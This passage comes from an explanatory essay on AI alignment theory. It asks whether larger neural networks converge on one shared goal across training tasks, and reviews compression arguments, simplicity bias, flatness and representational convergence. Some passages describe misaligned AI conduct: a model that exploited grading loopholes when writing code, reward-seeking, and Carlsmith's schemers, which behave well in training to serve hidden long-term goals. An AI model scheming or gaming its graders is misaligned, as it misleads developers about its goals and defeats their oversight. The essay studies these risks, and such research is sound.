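# Does making a model larger push it toward a single goal across its tasks?

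## The compression argument and what "larger" means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose tasks and a way to score the results, and a training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the score. Any goal the finished network has is a by-product of this process.

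Large language models train on many kinds of task, first by predicting text and then through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever computation produced the good ones. This process could produce two quite different networks. One has a task-specific rule for each kind of work, meaning a learned behaviour or aim that is active only there. The other has a shared goal, one aim that drives behaviour across many tasks, such as "find out what counts as success here and bring it about". The difference matters for safety because a faulty shared goal acts everywhere, including in situations that no training task resembled, whereas the harm from a faulty rule for filling in spreadsheets is limited to spreadsheets.

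According to the compression argument, a model will use a single goal across its tasks because one goal takes up less space than a thousand separate ones. Researchers disagree about whether this effect grows or fades as models get larger, partly because "larger" can mean at least four different changes.

### The argument in four steps

1. Developers train one network on many tasks together, and the tasks differ in what counts as success.
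2. Most of these tasks require a world model, the part of a network that represents facts and concepts, as distinct from what it aims at. A network with a good world model can work out from the situation what a task demands, so one general aim plus the world model can replace many stored aims.
3. Training favours compact solutions over sprawling ones that score equally well.
4. A general aim therefore forms and drives behaviour across the tasks.

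Compression pressure here means anything in training that favours one compact solution over many separate ones with the same score. The third step depends on this pressure.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out most of the groundwork in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training produces a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible actions or plans against an objective represented inside it. Tic-tac-toe gives no reason to expect one, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. But for a long maze, listing every turn of the route takes many more bits than describing a general path-finding procedure, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

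Task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks or environments in training, strengthens the case, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of why. Suppose an environment has N instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of "optimization power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, at the moment of acting, uses up f(x) of the budget. The remainder goes into ready-made responses, and training has to spread it over all N instances. Each instance then benefits from

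(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. One more bit of runtime search gives every instance a full bit and costs each of them only a 1/N share of the training it displaced. With 1,000 instances, further search is worth building until one more bit of it costs 1,000 bits of training. Parameter count does not appear in the expression. It can enter only from the side, because a network has a limited amount of computation to search with, and a larger one may have more.

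"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two opposing effects of a network's capacity, which is roughly how much information its parameters can store. A larger capacity widens the range of algorithms that training could find, which makes it more likely that one of them is a mesa-optimizer. But a tight capacity forces compression, because training has to find compact policies to get as much performance as it can from limited room. The paper also discusses inductive bias, a training method's built-in leaning toward some solutions over others. A lookup table that learns the right output for each input separately will never become a mesa-optimizer, however many entries it has.

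In these examples, a method of search compresses well, but a network could use one search procedure for 1,000 different objectives, much as one route planner serves drivers with different destinations. Later writers have suggested that compression could also favour a single objective. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which drives RL would reinforce, suggests that general motivations may have an advantage because they can produce high-scoring behaviour in every context while taking fewer parameters to represent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) likewise treats "a single goal that applies across all contexts" as a kind of simplicity that training might favour. The first essay also treats a kludge, its term for a collection of narrower motivations that together earn full reward, as a serious alternative.

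### A thousand tasks, two designs

Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 tasks, such as repairing code, booking travel and reconciling accounts. Design A stores 1,000 entries, each of which pairs a way of recognising a task with the aim to pursue in it. Design B stores one aim, which is to find out what counts as success in the present task and achieve it. It infers the particular target from the instructions, files and other available context. Both designs have the same world model and get full marks in training.

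The argument compares A and B by description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down. In an invented example, if each of the 1,000 entries in A's table takes 100 bits, the table takes 100,000. If B's aim takes 200 bits and the extra machinery for inferring targets takes 20,000, B is shorter by 79,800 bits. With only 100 tasks, the table would take 10,000 bits and A would be shorter. The two are equal in length at 202 tasks. Nobody knows the real figures, though by the estimates in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the bits needed to specify an aim are tiny compared with a trillion parameters.

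B still needs the information that A stored, because each task still has its own target. In B, the context specifies the target, and the network extracts it from the context each time. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a published talk, makes the same distinction between weights and activations, the temporary values that a network computes while it runs. It argues that what a model works out at runtime need not be stored in its weights, so the model is somewhat slower but no more complex.

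That move has drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues describe stored aims as a kind of pre-computation, which saves the network from having to deduce at every step what would serve the final objective and from the errors such deductions bring. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would first have to conclude that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than simply disliking pain.

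The context must also contain the information. Early humans had no sensory evidence of DNA, so they could not have inferred the concept, and evolution would have had to build it in. Similarly, if two tasks look identical to the agent but the grader rewards different things in each, B cannot infer the difference from context and has to store it. The saving is therefore largest when the context states the task's target explicitly, as an instruction in plain English does. Language models can also work out a new task from examples in the input without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning.

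Actual networks may well fall between designs A and B. A network could have one general goal plus shortcuts for familiar tasks, or a table with a dozen entries that each cover a family of tasks. Developers could not tell which design they had from scores on the original 1,000 tasks. A 1,001st task might show them, because A has no entry for it, while B can infer a target and pursue it.

Any behaviour fits some goal if the description is loose enough. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a bottle cap behaves as if its objective were to behave like a bottle cap. Design A could likewise be described as an agent that "seeks success". The claim that a network has a shared goal is only interesting if the same internal aim guides its behaviour in many tasks, so that knowing the aim helps to predict what the network does in a new one.

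### Where compression pressure might come from

A network with a trillion parameters has the capacity to compute a function with a very long description, but the function it learns may still have a short one. If ten points lie on a straight line, a formula with two coefficients fits them. A formula with fifty coefficients can also fit them in infinitely many ways, most of which swing wildly between the points. The second formula is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Large networks are often overparameterized too, so the data alone do not determine which of the fitting functions training will find. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simpler functions among those that fit.

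"Simpler" has more than one meaning. Carlsmith separates the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in ordinary code from the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. The first measure depends on the choice of programming language. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because parameters are a resource that training has to manage. A third measure, the simplicity of the goal alone, causes further confusion. "Maximise hydrogen" may be a very short goal, but an agent that pursued it would need much extra reasoning to see why it should book anyone's travel. A comparison of the two designs should therefore measure the simplicity of each as a whole, including the reasoning it needs to act on its goals.

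Training may favour the arrangement that needs fewer parameters because the parameters it frees can serve other tasks and raise the score. Carlsmith finds this reason the most convincing. He also cites some experiments, which he has not examined closely, indicating that randomly chosen parameters produce simple functions more often than complex ones even before training. A third possible reason is regularization, in which developers penalize large weights or build in constraints such as shared weights.

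Another mechanism, mostly separate from storage, is how often training reinforces a pattern. A general pattern is useful on many training examples, so many examples strengthen it, while a narrow one is reinforced only when its own task comes up. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this with how language models come to rely on general regularities of text instead of memorising passages.

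Size may affect these mechanisms differently. Competition for room should ease as a model gets larger. A bias present from the start could persist in a huge network, or even grow. Reinforcement across many tasks depends on the number of tasks. Much of the disagreement about larger models is about which mechanism has the largest effect.

### Four kinds of scale

In the simplest sense, a "larger" model is one with more parameters. In the running example, the agent gets more parameters while the 1,000 tasks, the examples and the training schedule stay the same. Design A's table then takes up a smaller share of the agent's capacity.

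The amount of data has a separate, less obvious effect. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest two-part message, made up of the bits that describe the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions on the data. Only the second part grows with the number of examples. With enough examples, a longer but more accurate model therefore gives a shorter total message, because it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the description. They tested this on images of handwritten digits that carried a crude colour cue, the shape of the digit, and small watermarks that a network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. As the data grew, the networks changed which cues they relied on, as the theory predicted.

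Suppose B sometimes misreads its situation and so needs a hundredth of a bit more per example than A. B's advantage of 79,800 bits would then be gone after about eight million examples. More data on the same tasks can therefore favour A's table, if it is more accurate, whereas more tasks lengthen the table and favour B.

Task diversity is that second kind of growth, and the number of tasks can overstate it. A thousand coding problems that all reward passing the tests share one standard of success. If developers use only a few grading schemes, a model can succeed with a few aims, one for each scheme.

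Developers can also increase the amount of RL by running more attempts on the same tasks. This gives training longer to strengthen whatever already earns reward, and it can change traits that the reward doesn't target. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe how these traits become more or less common as training shifts probability toward some outputs and away from others. They also note that the compute used for RL is growing rapidly.

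Successive generations of commercial models usually differ in several of these respects at once. Even "more compute" is ambiguous. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains the standard approximation that the computation for initial training is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The same increase in compute could therefore come from more parameters, more text, or some of each. RL environments grow on their own schedule. Epoch AI interviewed people working on them and reported that mathematics and coding came first, that office tasks such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets are now a major area of growth, and that adding quantity without losing quality is hard.

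If a new model pursues more consistent aims than its predecessor, the extra parameters may not be the cause. To isolate their effect, researchers need to compare models that share data, tasks and RL and differ only in parameter count. They also have to choose whether to compare the models after equal training time or at equal performance, because larger networks often learn faster.

### Shared knowledge and shared goals

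A network may use the same understanding to pursue different goals, just as two chess players can understand the game in the same way while one plays to win and the other, teaching a child, plays to lose. The agent with 1,000 tasks could use a single representation of "what the customer asked for" in all of them, but aim to satisfy the customer in one task and to close the ticket quickly in another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a real case of split aims, in which a model studied by Anthropic researchers pursued loopholes in the grading when it wrote code but behaved as its developers intended in chat.

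The distinction weakens the compression argument in one respect. Nearly everything that takes up much space in a network belongs to the world model, which every design needs. Once the world model contains a concept, turning that concept into a goal may take little more than a pointer to it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic appreciation of what is imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who has both concepts, it is not clear that pursuing one takes more machinery than pursuing the other. If goals add so little to a network's size, sharing them across tasks saves little space compared with the large saving from sharing knowledge.

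Carlsmith raises a second doubt. A bias toward simplicity helps with beliefs because the world tends to have simple patterns, so simple theories are more often right. Goals can't be right or wrong in this way (unless some form of moral realism is true), so this explanation of the bias does not apply to them.

*Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become coherent, compares this process to the development of scientific and moral theories. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity, and utilitarians treat many ordinary moral intuitions as special cases of concern for welfare. An AI's many early values might similarly become instances of a broader one. The essay also notes that a simple value can require a more complicated world model, because the agent has to work out which actions serve it, so the network as a whole may not get simpler.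 However, values and world models are not always clearly separate. Networks represent both using the same concepts, so a change that simplifies one could simplify the other.

Many measurements therefore provide evidence only about knowledge. Transfer, for example, is the improvement on one task caused by training on another. The improvement may come from a concept, a skill or an aim learned in the other task, and the score can't be used to distinguish between them.

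### Three views

The first view is that larger networks are pushed harder toward a single goal. Its supporters expect larger networks to find simpler and more general solutions, and think this applies to goals as well as skills.

On the second view, spare capacity lets a model keep separate goals. If compactness matters mainly because capacity is limited, a network with capacity to spare gains little from merging its goals. *Value systematization* similarly observes that human brains are far more constrained in size and data than artificial networks, which may therefore have less need for simple values.

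On the third view, size plays a minor role, and what matters more is task variety and training dynamics (the path by which a network reaches its final state). One question is whether the network learns new features during training (the rich regime) or mostly reweights the features it started with (the lazy regime). Another is how easily a habit learned in one environment spreads to the next. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model in which the number of environments drives the emergence of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader or training process will reward.

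The disagreement depends on three factual questions. The first is whether networks learn compact solutions because their capacity is limited, or would still do so with capacity to spare. The second is whether this tendency affects a network's aims or only its knowledge. The third is whether the aims change at all when the parameter count rises but the tasks, the data and the amount of RL stay fixed.

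## The view that larger networks are pushed harder toward one goal

If larger networks are pushed harder toward one goal, adding parameters to the agent with 1,000 tasks should make it more likely to pursue a single goal across them, even though the added parameters also make it easier to store the table of separate goals.

This view depends on three claims. Larger networks must end up with simpler solutions than smaller ones do, the simplest solution to a wide range of tasks must be a general one rather than a collection of shortcuts, and the tendency toward simpler solutions must affect a network's goals as well as its knowledge. Experiments give some support to the first claim and almost none to the third.

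### How extra parameters could favour simple solutions

Training a network ends on one of the parameter settings that fit the training data. If training reaches each kind of solution roughly in proportion to how many of these settings produce it, the most likely result is the kind with the most settings.

Some solutions tolerate changes to their parameters better than others. When a network has memorized many exceptions, a small change to any of a large number of parameters can spoil the fit. A simpler solution may depend on only a few combinations of parameters and leave the others free to vary. Researchers call a solution flat if the training error hardly rises when its parameters change. Flat solutions take up many entries on the list. They are also compressible, since one can round off or leave out parameters whose values hardly matter.

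Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that flat solutions fill a larger share of the space of parameter settings as a network gains parameters. A larger network can represent more functions that overfit, meaning they match the training data but fail on new cases, but the number of settings that work on both grows even faster. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data. On new data, the resulting networks were competitive with networks trained in the usual way, which would be surprising if most settings that fit the training data failed on new cases.

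In a simple count, adding parameters does not change how much more common the simpler solution is, which leaves a gap in this argument. Suppose every parameter is a switch with two positions. A solution that fixes 20 switches and leaves the others free takes up one in 2^20 of all settings, and one that fixes 50 takes up one in 2^50, so the simpler solution is about a billion times more common. Adding 1,000 switches that neither solution uses multiplies the number of settings for both by 2^1,000, so the ratio stays the same. Likewise, the invented agent's table of aims took 100,000 bits while the shared aim and its machinery took 20,200, so the shared aim would be 2^79,800 times more common whether the network is small or huge.

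A preference for short solutions therefore doesn't get stronger just because a network is larger. The extra parameters also have to make the general solution easier to implement relative to the alternatives. For example, a small network may not have enough parameters to infer each task's target, in which case only a larger one can use the general solution.

Redundancy is another explanation. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of noisy readings, with weights that must add up to 1. With a single reading, the weight has to be 1 and the prediction contains all of the noise. With 100 independent readings, the solution with the smallest weights gives each of them 0.01. The typical error is then a tenth of what it was with one reading, and a mistake in any one weight has little effect. Wilson gives a similar explanation for linear models, in which the signal spreads over more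 parameters as their number grows and the data constrain each one less. He calls it a "fascinating open question" why the same should happen in deep networks, so the case there rests mostly on experiments.

### Flatness in wider networks

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured flatness with a quantity called effective dimensionality. It counts roughly how many directions in the space of parameters the data have pinned down. For each direction, let λ be the curvature of the training error, which says how sharply the error rises when the parameters move that way. Then

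N_eff = Σ λ / (λ + z)

where z is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above z adds about 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below z adds almost nothing. If a model with three parameters had curvatures of 99, 99 and 0.01, and z were 1, its effective dimensionality would be about 1.99.

To check that the flat directions make no difference, Maddox and colleagues trained a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the parameters a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions left every classification unchanged, while moving them only 0.1 along the three steepest shifted the boundary between the classes substantially.

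They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at many widths on the same photographs. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, widening them further lowered their effective dimensionality and improved their performance on new images. This is a fairly clean test of the effect of parameter count, since the data and the task stayed fixed.

However, the effect of adding parameters depends on whether they make the network wider or deeper. In a related experiment on networks of varying width and depth, those with a few wide layers fitted the training images but did badly on new ones and had a high effective dimensionality. Deeper networks did better on new images and had a lower effective dimensionality. Curvature also depends on how the parameters are expressed, so the measure only allows comparisons between networks of the same form. A low effective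 dimensionality means that the data constrain few directions, but this does not show that the network uses one rule where a smaller network would use several.

### Whether larger models compress to smaller files

Wilson makes the stronger claim that, after training, a model with more parameters can take less total memory to store than one with fewer. If this were generally true, it would be striking evidence for the view, because it would mean that larger networks contain less information, not just that they leave more of their capacity unused.

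The best support comes from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained versions of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million to 849 million parameters on the same text. For each version, they trained far fewer numbers than the model has weights, and a fixed random procedure expanded those numbers into changes to the weights. Storing the model then takes only these numbers, a few settings and the random seed that regenerates everything else. They calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the model's error on new documents by adding a penalty, which grows with this compressed size, to its training error.

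| Parameters | Guaranteed maximum, bits per token | Guaranteed maximum, wrong next-token guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% |

Random guessing needs 15.62 bits per token. All four larger models got a slightly better guarantee on bits than the smallest, and the middle-sized model got the best. The guarantees on wrong guesses show no clear improvement with size, and Lotfi and colleagues report that such measures tend to favour smaller models. However, much larger models needed fewer bits in total for the model plus the training text encoded with its help. The researchers tuned the smallest model much more thoroughly than the others, so the larger ones could probably do better than the table shows.

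A more serious limitation is that these models were very weak. The compressed version of the smallest one needed 10.53 bits per token on text held back from training, compared with 4.35 for the same design trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The models lacked most of what an ordinary language model learns. That missing part could well take up more room in a larger network, and this experiment could not detect that.

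In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues studied ordinary LLaMA models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger models predicted text better but had a larger compressed size, the opposite of Wilson's claim. This result isn't decisive either, because the compression only rounded each weight to 2, 3 or 4 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes at least 140 billion bits, while one with 7 billion takes at most 28 billion. The largest model would have compressed to a larger size than the smallest however simple the function it had learned.

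Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* by bounding how much information passes from the training data into the model. They studied the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at the point in training where it had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. Information in the model grew more slowly than the number of parameters. On this trend, a model ten times larger would hold less than ten times as much information.

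The data grew along with the models in that study, so the study can't isolate the effect of parameters. Still, it fits the LLaMA result better than it fits the claim about total memory. Larger language models seem to use a smaller share of their capacity while containing more overall. That is compatible with a stronger tendency toward simple solutions, but we would also expect it if larger models had spare capacity and kept more separate rules.

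### Simpler predictions from larger language models

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested the tendency more directly. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the position i with the number 2 using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, and measured how much probability different versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence.

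The probability that the models gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence became more complex. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. Wilson describes this as larger models generating simpler sequences, but the comparison between sizes measured the probabilities that models gave to sequences the researchers supplied, not what the models wrote.

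Another, more ordinary explanation for the result is that a more capable model is better at recognising the formula behind a sequence, so it predicts the next number with more confidence. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, already produced repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones, and training strengthened this bias toward simplicity. But the GPT-3 comparison used trained models, so it does not show whether size strengthens the built-in bias or only helps a model learn that number sequences in text usually follow a pattern.

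### Simple solutions can be shortcuts

The main objection to this view is that the simplest solution may be a shallow cue that happens to give the right answer in training, rather than a single goal across tasks.

The classic demonstration is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). It used datasets in which several features could each predict the correct label, and ranked them from simple to complex by how many straight pieces a dividing line needs to separate the classes. One dataset had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. A network with 2,000 hidden units learned to use only the simple feature. Scrambling the other 249 did not change its accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Image classifiers trained on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck likewise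 used only the digit.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. Networks with one or two layers of 100, 200 or 300 units all scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Given only the complex features, the same networks reached 100%. So tripling the width did not make the networks switch to the more accurate features. These networks are small, the data is artificial, and modern language models are very different, but the experiment shows that a network can favor simple rules without favoring general ones.

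Later work suggests that the effect of size depends on the data. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) combined an easy image task, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, such as telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. When a ResNet-18 learned both tasks together, the gap in accuracy between them was about 1.19 times as large as when separate networks learned each task alone. The network trained on both did better on the easy task at the expense of the hard one. As they widened the network, this ratio fell almost to 1.

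That result counts against the idea that a larger network always has a stronger simplicity bias, because extra width reduced the favouritism toward the easy task. Bell and Sagun also describe earlier findings by Sagawa and colleagues that overparameterized networks typically relied more on misleading cues, but that extra parameters became helpful as the groups in the data became more balanced. The digit experiments by Marty and colleagues showed that the amount of data matters too.

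Shortcuts can make either the table or a single aim more compact for the agent with 1,000 tasks. Each task may have its own simple cue, such as a confirmation number for travel bookings or a zero balance for accounts. In the invented example, the shared aim and its machinery take 20,200 bits, so 1,000 cues would be more compact if they averaged less than about 20 bits each. Compression would then favour the table. But if one cue works for every task, such as a message from the grader that the task has succeeded, compression would favour a single aim, though a shallow one that the developers probably did not intend.

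### Why different networks might converge

Supporters of the view respond to the problem of shortcuts by arguing that a trick that works for one task rarely works for thousands. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) develop this reply into a broader theory that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are coming to represent the world in the same way. A representation here is the list of numbers into which a network converts an input such as a picture or a sentence. Huh and colleagues offer three hypotheses about why representations might converge.

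According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Each new task rules out some of the candidates, including those that depend on tricks specific to the old tasks. The remaining representations are likely to reflect how the world works, because doing so is useful for nearly every task.

According to the capacity hypothesis, a larger network is more likely to be able to compute the best representation. Two large networks can therefore both learn it, whereas two small networks that can't compute it may learn different approximations. This explanation of why size matters doesn't depend on flatness or a preference for simplicity.

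A large network that can represent the best solution may not learn it in training, because it can also fit the same data in many more complicated ways. The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses this problem by proposing that deep networks tend toward simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Huh and colleagues rely on the kind of evidence that Wilson assembles for this hypothesis, so the doubts about compression and shortcuts apply to their argument too.

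Of the three arguments, multitask scaling best answers the problem of shortcuts. But it concerns the variety of tasks, so it would apply even to a network that didn't grow. Huh and colleagues also accept that it may fail for specialised systems. A program that predicts protein structure might share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and for a narrow job a shortcut may be more efficient than an accurate picture of reality.

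### How strong the convergence is

To measure convergence between two networks, Huh and colleagues took a set of images and found each image's nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the other images that the network represented as most similar to it. They then calculated the proportion of neighbours that the two networks shared, so a score of 1 means that the neighbours are identical. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from each other in many ways.

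The researchers extended the method to language models by using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether the two models grouped the pairs alike. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings resembled those of the vision models. Language models whose groupings were closer to the vision models' also tended to score higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

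Yet the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. If a test looked at the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of them by chance. A score of 0.16 would then be well above chance, but most of the neighbours would still differ. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that part of the gap comes from information missing from the captions.

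The measurements also give only limited evidence about size. In the comparison with vision models, Huh and colleagues ordered the language models by how well they predicted text, which can improve with more data or better training as well as with more parameters. One of their results suggests that training matters a great deal. Vision models trained on pictures paired with text were especially similar to language models, but became less similar after further training on one image classification task, even though their size stayed the same.

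Size can also inflate a similarity score without any real convergence. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs that could match well by chance, while two 10-layer networks have only 100. Some other similarity measures also give wider networks higher scores when there are few test items. A fair comparison would check each score against what networks of the same width and depth get when the captions are paired with the wrong pictures. The score of 0.16 does not include this correction.

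Even perfect convergence would only mean that networks had become similar to each other. Two networks could have identical representations and each use them to store the same 1,000 separate aims rather than a single goal.

### From shared concepts to a shared goal

The argument about motives assumes that goals are made of the same concepts as knowledge. Suppose the agent first learns to make tests pass in coding tasks, to make the figures agree in accounting tasks and to match the requested dates when it books travel. A small network may have no concept that covers all three. A larger one might learn the concept of what the person who set the task wants, because that concept helps it predict text and behaviour in many situations. The narrow aims can then become instances of a broader aim, doing what that person wants, and the agent would make tests pass because that is usually what the person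 wants from code.

Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization*. According to the strongest version of the argument, it happens more in larger models. A broad aim requires extra reasoning, and a larger model has a richer world model to reason with and may make fewer mistakes when it derives the narrow aims from the broad one. The main disadvantage of a shared goal would therefore shrink as models grow, while the goal would still be more compact than a set of separate ones.

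The two kinds of agent would behave differently when a narrow aim conflicts with the broad one. If the tests for a piece of code contain an error, an agent that aims only to pass tests will write code that reproduces the error. An agent that treats passing tests as one way of serving the user will report the error or fix the tests.

This step from concepts to motives has the least evidence. The studies of flatness, file size and similarity measured how networks fit data or represent inputs. None varied the number of parameters and then checked whether separate aims had merged. Ngo's case relies on analogies with science and moral philosophy, where people revise their theories deliberately and often argue about them for decades, but gradient descent involves neither deliberate revision nor argument. Experiments on whether larger models have more consistent preferences address the question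 more directly, although a model can have consistent preferences without having a single goal.

Merging aims may save little space, and aims might also differ from concepts in how training corrects them. A mistaken concept tends to cause errors in many tasks, which creates pressure to correct it. A narrow aim that earns a perfect score in its own task causes no errors in training, so the score creates no pressure to replace it with a broader aim. Any such pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as penalties on large weights or random drift toward flatter solutions. A broad aim would have a better chance if it formed before training had strengthened the narrow ones.

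Even strong pressure to merge narrow aims into a broad one would not determine which broad aim results. Doing what the user wants, getting a high score from the grader, and producing work that looks finished could each cover the same narrow aims in training. The descriptions of these broad aims may differ in length by only a few bits, so compression alone gives little reason to expect one over the others.

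## The view that spare capacity lets separate goals survive

A few bits are a tiny part of a network with a trillion parameters. According to the second view, even much larger savings are negligible, so a large enough agent could keep a separate aim for each of its 1,000 tasks using almost none of its capacity.

The most detailed estimates come from *Simplicity arguments*, part of Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves a long-term goal of its own. Some writers expect training to produce schemers because many different goals could lead a model to scheme, and some of those goals could be very simple. Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but he thinks the difference may be very small. He compares one goal with another, whereas the compression argument compares one goal with many,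 but the same arithmetic works for both comparisons.

### How little a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. Models like GPT-4 seem to represent a very large number of complex concepts, such as honesty, with something like a trillion parameters. Suppose such a model has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, and that together they use at most 1% of its parameters, or 10 billion. Each concept then uses at most a million parameters on average. If some other goal needed only one parameter, a model that had it in place of honesty would use 999,999 fewer parameters, about a millionth of its capacity. Carlsmith considers this estimate quite conservative. Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and if the model had that many concepts of this kind, each would use at most 20,000 parameters on average.

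Even these figures overstate the saving, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty whatever its goal is, and pursuing honesty may then take only a pointer to that concept. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits for the average concept. At one parameter per bit, pointing at a typical concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the easiest one. That is one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity, and even less if a parameter can store more than one bit. Assuming far fewer concepts changes little, since even a million would need addresses of about 20 bits.

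The difference between two particular goals could be smaller still. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is the 15th concept and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. Their addresses have 4 and 17 binary digits, so a model pursuing wabi-sabi would need 13 more bits than one pursuing pleasure. He doubts that anyone should rely on this picture.

The agent with 1,000 tasks would need 1,000 pointers. At 50 bits each they come to 50,000 bits, and the agent also needs a way to recognise each task. In the invented example, one shared aim saved 79,800 bits overall. At one parameter per bit, the savings take up these shares of networks of different sizes:

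| Parameters in the network | Share saved by a simpler pointer (50) | Share saved by a shared aim (79,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 12.5 million |

In Carlsmith's preferred explanation, simplicity helps by freeing parameters. The benefit then depends on how much those parameters can add, which is less in a larger network. If the error that more parameters could remove falls with the cube root of their number, going from a billion parameters to a trillion makes this error ten times smaller. The 79,800 freed parameters' share of the network is also a thousand times smaller, so they remove a thousandth of the proportion of this error that they did before. Together, these effects make the benefit of merging the aims 10,000 times smaller.

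This argument doesn't require any parameters to be idle. A language model trained on trillions of words always has more to learn, so it may use its whole capacity and still gain almost nothing by merging its aims. The 79,800 bits freed by merging could hold about 10 kilobytes of other information, or a few pages of plain text. Gradient descent also estimates each adjustment from a random batch of examples, and the noise in those estimates could easily outweigh such a small benefit.

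### When fifty bits are decisive

If training favours simple solutions for some reason other than lack of room, the share of capacity that a goal takes up is the wrong measure. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the chance that training ends at a given solution. A goal that needs 50 more bits than a simpler one is then 2^50, or about 10^15, times less likely. As in the earlier example of the switches, this ratio is the same in a network of any size.

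50 bits can be negligible or overwhelming, depending on how training works. The pressure to merge aims fades with size if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters. But if each extra bit halves the odds of training reaching a solution, the pressure stays the same as models grow, and spare capacity doesn't protect separate aims.

The halving rule describes a prior, the probability of each solution before the network sees any data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether a prior can predict the outcome of ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They compared how often SGD reaches each solution with how often random draws of the parameters would produce it, counting only draws that fit the training data. Almost no random draws fit, so they calculated the probabilities for random draws with an approximation that is exact for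 infinitely wide networks.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts, each time until the network made no errors on 10,000 training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. About 10^30 labellings are possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results. The same few dominated the random draws, and each one's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random drawing. SGD therefore mostly found solutions that were already common among networks with random weights. Changing the optimiser or training settings such as batch size made smaller differences.

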